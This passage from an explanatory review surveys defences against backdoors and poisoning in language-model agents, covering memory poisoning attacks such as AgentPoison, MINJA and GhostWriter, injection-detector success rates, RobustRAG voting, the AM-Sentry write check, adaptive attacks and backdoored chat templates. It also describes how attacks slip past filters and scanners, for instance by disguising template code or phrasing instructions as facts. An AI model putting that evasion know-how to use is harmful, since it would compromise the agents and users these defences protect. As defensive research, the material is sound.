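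Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easy rule, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together as they got more examples. With the cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

Kaneko's argument depends on the defender having examples labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor. An investigation after an attack might provide these, but someone inspecting a newly downloaded model has none. The result therefore applies to working out a trigger rule from known cases, not to discovering that a model has a backdoor.

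A defender may also be able to block a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that adds random noise to each input several times and averages the outputs, so a small change to the input can't change the average much. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can choose a larger trigger.

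## How can a system be protected from backdoors in its context?

A backdoor in a prompt, template or memory leaves the model's weights unchanged, so scanning the weights can't reveal it. The defender has to examine what the system reads. Once they find the malicious text, they can delete it without retraining the model.

Finding every bad entry in an agent's memory is hard because most contain nothing that a reader would recognise as an attack, and agents may copy them into new entries, as happened with all five memory systems in *MemoryDojo*. Restoring a backup from before the attack removes the copies too, but it also removes everything useful the agent has learned since the backup.

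### Filtering what comes in

Chen and colleagues tested AgentPoison against two filters that act on the user's request. One rejects requests with high perplexity, meaning their wording is hard to predict. The other has a language model rephrase each request to try to destroy the trigger. The table shows end-to-end success rates for agents based on GPT-3.5.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Rephrasing |
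|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, AgentPoison | 56.8% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| Driving, GCG | 37.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Questions, AgentPoison | 58.6% | 61.2% | 62.0% |
| Questions, GCG | 38.4% | 24.0% | 28.0% |

The perplexity filter nearly stopped the GCG attack on the driving agent because GCG produces strings of odd characters. It did little against AgentPoison, which requires its trigger to be coherent and so produces one that reads like ordinary text. Without that requirement, the perplexity of triggered driving requests rose from 14.8 to 36.6. The AgentPoison test therefore measured the filter against an attacker who had prepared for such a filter.

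The slight rise for the question-answering agent may have come from questions that rephrasing made harder to answer. The agent's ordinary mistakes also count as successful attacks, so the rise doesn't show that the filters helped the attacker.

Other filters check the documents and emails an agent reads. Dash and colleagues tried four prompt-injection detectors on their memory attacks. They divided these attacks into those with visible signs, such as commands or repeated claims, and those that read like ordinary content, such as a false login address in a company manual.

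| Detector | All attacks caught | With visible signs | Without visible signs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |

PromptArmor, the best of the four, uses a 70-billion-parameter language model to look for injected instructions. Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap when they ran PromptArmor with a GPT model on their GhostWriter emails. This version flagged 85% of the emails that contained orders, but only 6% of those that contained false statements or polite requests.

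A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but attacks are probably rare among the things an agent reads. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are malicious, $r$ the share of malicious inputs that the detector catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\Pr(\text{malicious}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the inputs that might lead to a memory write is malicious. For every 1,000 inputs, PromptArmor would raise about 10 false alarms and 0.68 true ones, so a reviewer would check about 16 alarms for each attack found. The detector would also miss about a third of the attacks. If the system blocked flagged inputs automatically, nobody would have to review them, but the agent would lose 1% of its legitimate inputs.

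Dash and colleagues also retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning and concluded that this made no meaningful difference. PIGuard was a partial exception. Its detection rate for attacks without visible signs rose from 18.34% to 46.66%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 0.33% to 5.33%. If one input in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

### Answering from each text separately

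A system can also limit the damage from a planted text without detecting it. Chong Xiang, Tong Wu and colleagues proposed RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024). The system gives the model one retrieved text at a time and then combines the separate answers, so a planted text can corrupt only the answer based on it.

The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose the search returns $k$ texts, $m$ of them planted. Among the answers from the other $k-m$ texts, let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the correct answer and $n_2$ the number for the most common wrong one. The attacker can do no better than give all $m$ votes to that wrong answer, or to a new one, so the correct answer is certain to win if

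$$n_1>n_2+m.$$

For example, if two of ten texts are planted and the other eight give five votes to the correct answer and two to a wrong one, the correct answer wins by at least five to four. If four texts are planted and the genuine texts vote four to one for the correct answer, the attacker can win by five to four. The guarantee holds whatever the planted texts contain, so knowing the method helps an attacker only if they can get more texts retrieved.

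AgentPoison is designed to fill the retrieved results with planted entries. When every retrieved entry is planted, as was usually the case in its tests, $n_1$ is zero and no genuine entries remain to outvote the planted ones. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that RobustRAG can hardly defend against their attack. PoisonedRAG poses the same problem, because it filled nearly all of the five places in the search results. RobustRAG is better suited to defending against an attack like Phantom, which plants a single document, provided that several genuine texts answer the question.

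Answering from each text separately takes one run of the model per text, and the model can't combine facts from different texts. Voting is also of little use for many personal memories. If an assistant has stored only one email address for a colleague, no other entries can outvote it. Torres and colleagues raise a similar objection to A-MemGuard, a 2025 defence that looks for memories that disagree with the consensus. It compares the reasoning that different memories lead to, but stored facts may offer no reasoning to compare.

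### Controlling what gets stored

Dash and colleagues argue that defences should check what an agent writes to its memory, not only what it reads. A login address in a web page may do no harm until the agent stores it as company policy. At that point the system can check whether a web page should be able to set company policy. This check doesn't require recognising the text as an attack.

Their simplest recommendation is a narrow rule on what the agent may store. As evidence, they note that OpenClaw stored far fewer false entries than the more permissive HERMES. But they also cite OpenClaw's instructions as an example of vague criteria, so the comparison doesn't test a precise rule.

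Another recommended defence is to record each entry's provenance, meaning where it came from. The system could then give less weight to entries from unknown senders or exclude them from decisions about payments and passwords. The software has to attach this record when the material arrives, because a language model can't reliably identify the source of a claim once several sources are mixed in its prompt. The record also has to be kept when the material is summarised, or a stranger's claim will appear to be the agent's own note.

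Even an accurate record of where text came from can mislead. The system would probably attribute the marketing prompts that Microsoft found to the user who clicked the link, and in the MINJA attack the attacker is one of the system's users.

#### A worked example of a write check

AM-Sentry, a defence by Torres and colleagues, combines provenance with a check on memories before they are stored. The check has three versions, each stricter than the last. An optional screen examines memories again when the agent retrieves them.

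In the middle version, a language model scores each proposed entry from 0 to 1 for the reliability of its origin ($o$), how far its content can be trusted ($r$), its usefulness ($u$) and the risk of its type ($y$). An instruction has a type score of 1, a workflow 0.7 and contact details only 0.1. Ordinary code then computes

$$U=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V=y(1-o),$$

and stores the entry if the usefulness score $U$ is above 0.4 and the vulnerability score $V$ is below 0.6.

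An instruction in an untrusted email, with an origin score of 0.2, gets a $V$ of 0.8, so the system rejects it. But $V$ cannot exceed 0.1 for contact details, however doubtful their origin. If the model rates a colleague's new address as essential ($u=1$) and completely untrustworthy ($r=0$), $U$ is 0.6 and the system stores it. Torres and colleagues use a false address as their example to explain GhostWriter, so under their formula this version can admit the attack it is meant to stop. In their tests with Gemini, it let through 70% to 84% of the attacks, depending on the memory system.

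The strictest version of AM-Sentry uses a seven-point checklist and rejects any entry that looks likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully. A second model then checks for signs that the attacker's text has manipulated the first model. This version admitted an average of 15% of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With the retrieval screen added, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish on the three larger models, and 20% on Llama. Without AM-Sentry, the agents acted on the false entries in about 60% of tests.

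Torres and colleagues chose the weights in these formulas by intuition, and they did not test attackers who knew about AM-Sentry. Such an attacker could write an email to pass the checklist, for example by presenting an instruction as a plain fact.

#### Entries that look harmless when the agent stores them

A check on one memory entry at a time can miss a danger that appears only later. According to *MemoryDojo*, filters admit records that become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or when a later trigger appears. In *MemPoison*'s tests on ten agents, poisoned memories moved the response towards the attacker's goal in 54.7% to 66.9% of cases without a defence. Memory sanitisation, which removes suspicious content from entries, reduced this to 27.27% overall, but the rate was 8.36% at the easiest of three difficulty levels and 36.99% at the hardest.

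MINJA also gets past checks of this kind. Sunil and colleagues report that its inventors found it could not be stopped effectively by sanitisation or by Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content. The inventors explained that the attacker's requests contain plausible reasoning and look harmless in context. For example, a request to use a different set of records can be a valid task.

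### Attackers who know the defence

*Hidden in Memory* gives the most direct evidence on attackers who know the defense. The researchers tested several ways of telling an assistant not to form memories from outside documents, then let the program that writes the attack text see the defended prompt and adapt to it.

The table shows how often the assistant stored a false entry meant to change its answers. "Refined instructions" are instructions that an automatic optimiser improved against evasive attacks. "Instructions and marking" combines simpler instructions with tags around all outside content.

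| Model | No defence | Refined instructions: ordinary → adapted attack | Instructions and marking: ordinary → adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
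| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

(The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for DeepSeek with refined instructions.)

The refined instructions stopped the ordinary attack almost completely on all six models, but the adapted attack got past them in almost two-thirds of cases on Kimi. Marking the outside content kept the attack's success rate on Kimi to about 3%, but it worked badly on DeepSeek even against the ordinary attack. A developer therefore can't choose a defence based on results from a different model.

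The adapted attack sometimes did worse than the ordinary one, for example against marking on DeepSeek. The search for better attack text evidently didn't always succeed, so even the zeros for Claude and Gemini show only that this search failed.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect poisoned documents from the models' internal activity. The probes could separate poisoned documents from clean ones well with as few as 125 training documents. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99. A probe trained on one model didn't work on another unless the researchers first aligned the two models' internal representations, and it then scored between 0.74 and 0.85. Probing also requires access to the model's internal activity.

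### What the defences cost

Nearly everything an agent stores is harmless, so a defence's drawbacks affect its owner even if no attack ever comes. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured these drawbacks by running four memory defences on long conversations that contained no attacks. Each run had 750 conversation turns and 255 questions about them, and Bhowmik ran each condition three times.

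Sanitisation and provenance checks blocked nothing. A language model that looked for anomalies blocked 9 of 2,250 turns, or 0.4%. The most intrusive defence was a reranker, which judges memories when the agent retrieves them. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but each question draws on several memories, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one. A blind audit of 50 of these decisions found only two that the memory's content justified.

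None of the defences measurably reduced answer accuracy, but the margins of error were 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. The result for provenance checks is also weak evidence of how they would affect an email assistant's accuracy. Torres and colleagues note that all the information in the LoCoMo conversations comes from a single source, so a provenance check had no unfamiliar sources to reject.

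They built their own test around a simulated working week with emails, meetings and changed deadlines. With the A-MEM memory system, either the strictest check or the retrieval screen typically lowered the similarity between the agent's answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss was more noticeable with Llama because the model rejected many legitimate memories. In *Hidden in Memory*, assistants with the refined instructions still saved memories reliably when users asked them to, but a direct request is the easiest case for such a defence. That result doesn't show whether an assistant would still remember a useful fact from a document.

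### Checking chat templates

Chat templates are easier to protect than memories because there is often a correct version to compare them with. Fogel and colleagues recommend extracting the template from a downloaded file and comparing it line by line with the one in the model developer's repository. They have released a tool that does this. The comparison shows any lines an attacker added, even if their purpose isn't obvious.

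The comparison also flags legitimate changes. Companies often edit templates to add their own instructions or safety rules, and Fogel and colleagues think the resulting false alarms would make a simple comparison impractical on a large scale. The task would be easier for a platform such as Hugging Face, whose GGUF files share only a few thousand distinct templates. It could review each template once instead of checking every file.

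They also suggest scanning for code that goes through the messages, looks for a particular phrase from the user and then adds instructions for the model, a combination typical of these backdoors. Such a scanner would have flagged both altered files in their evaluation, but an attacker who expected it could disguise the code. When the researchers uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the site's security scans raised no warning because they look for malware and unsafe file formats. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models, had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

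Defences against prompt injection are a poor substitute for checking the template. They usually target instructions in retrieved documents and tool results, but an altered template puts the attacker's instructions where the developer's normally go. On Agent Security Bench, the attack on Mistral-8B succeeded in 83.0% of triggered episodes without a defence. The rate was 78.7% with markers around outside content and 82.0% when the user's request was repeated after each tool result. Warning the model to ignore injected instructions reduced the rate to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

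A user who doesn't need a customised template can avoid having to check templates for backdoors by always running downloaded weights with the developer's original template.
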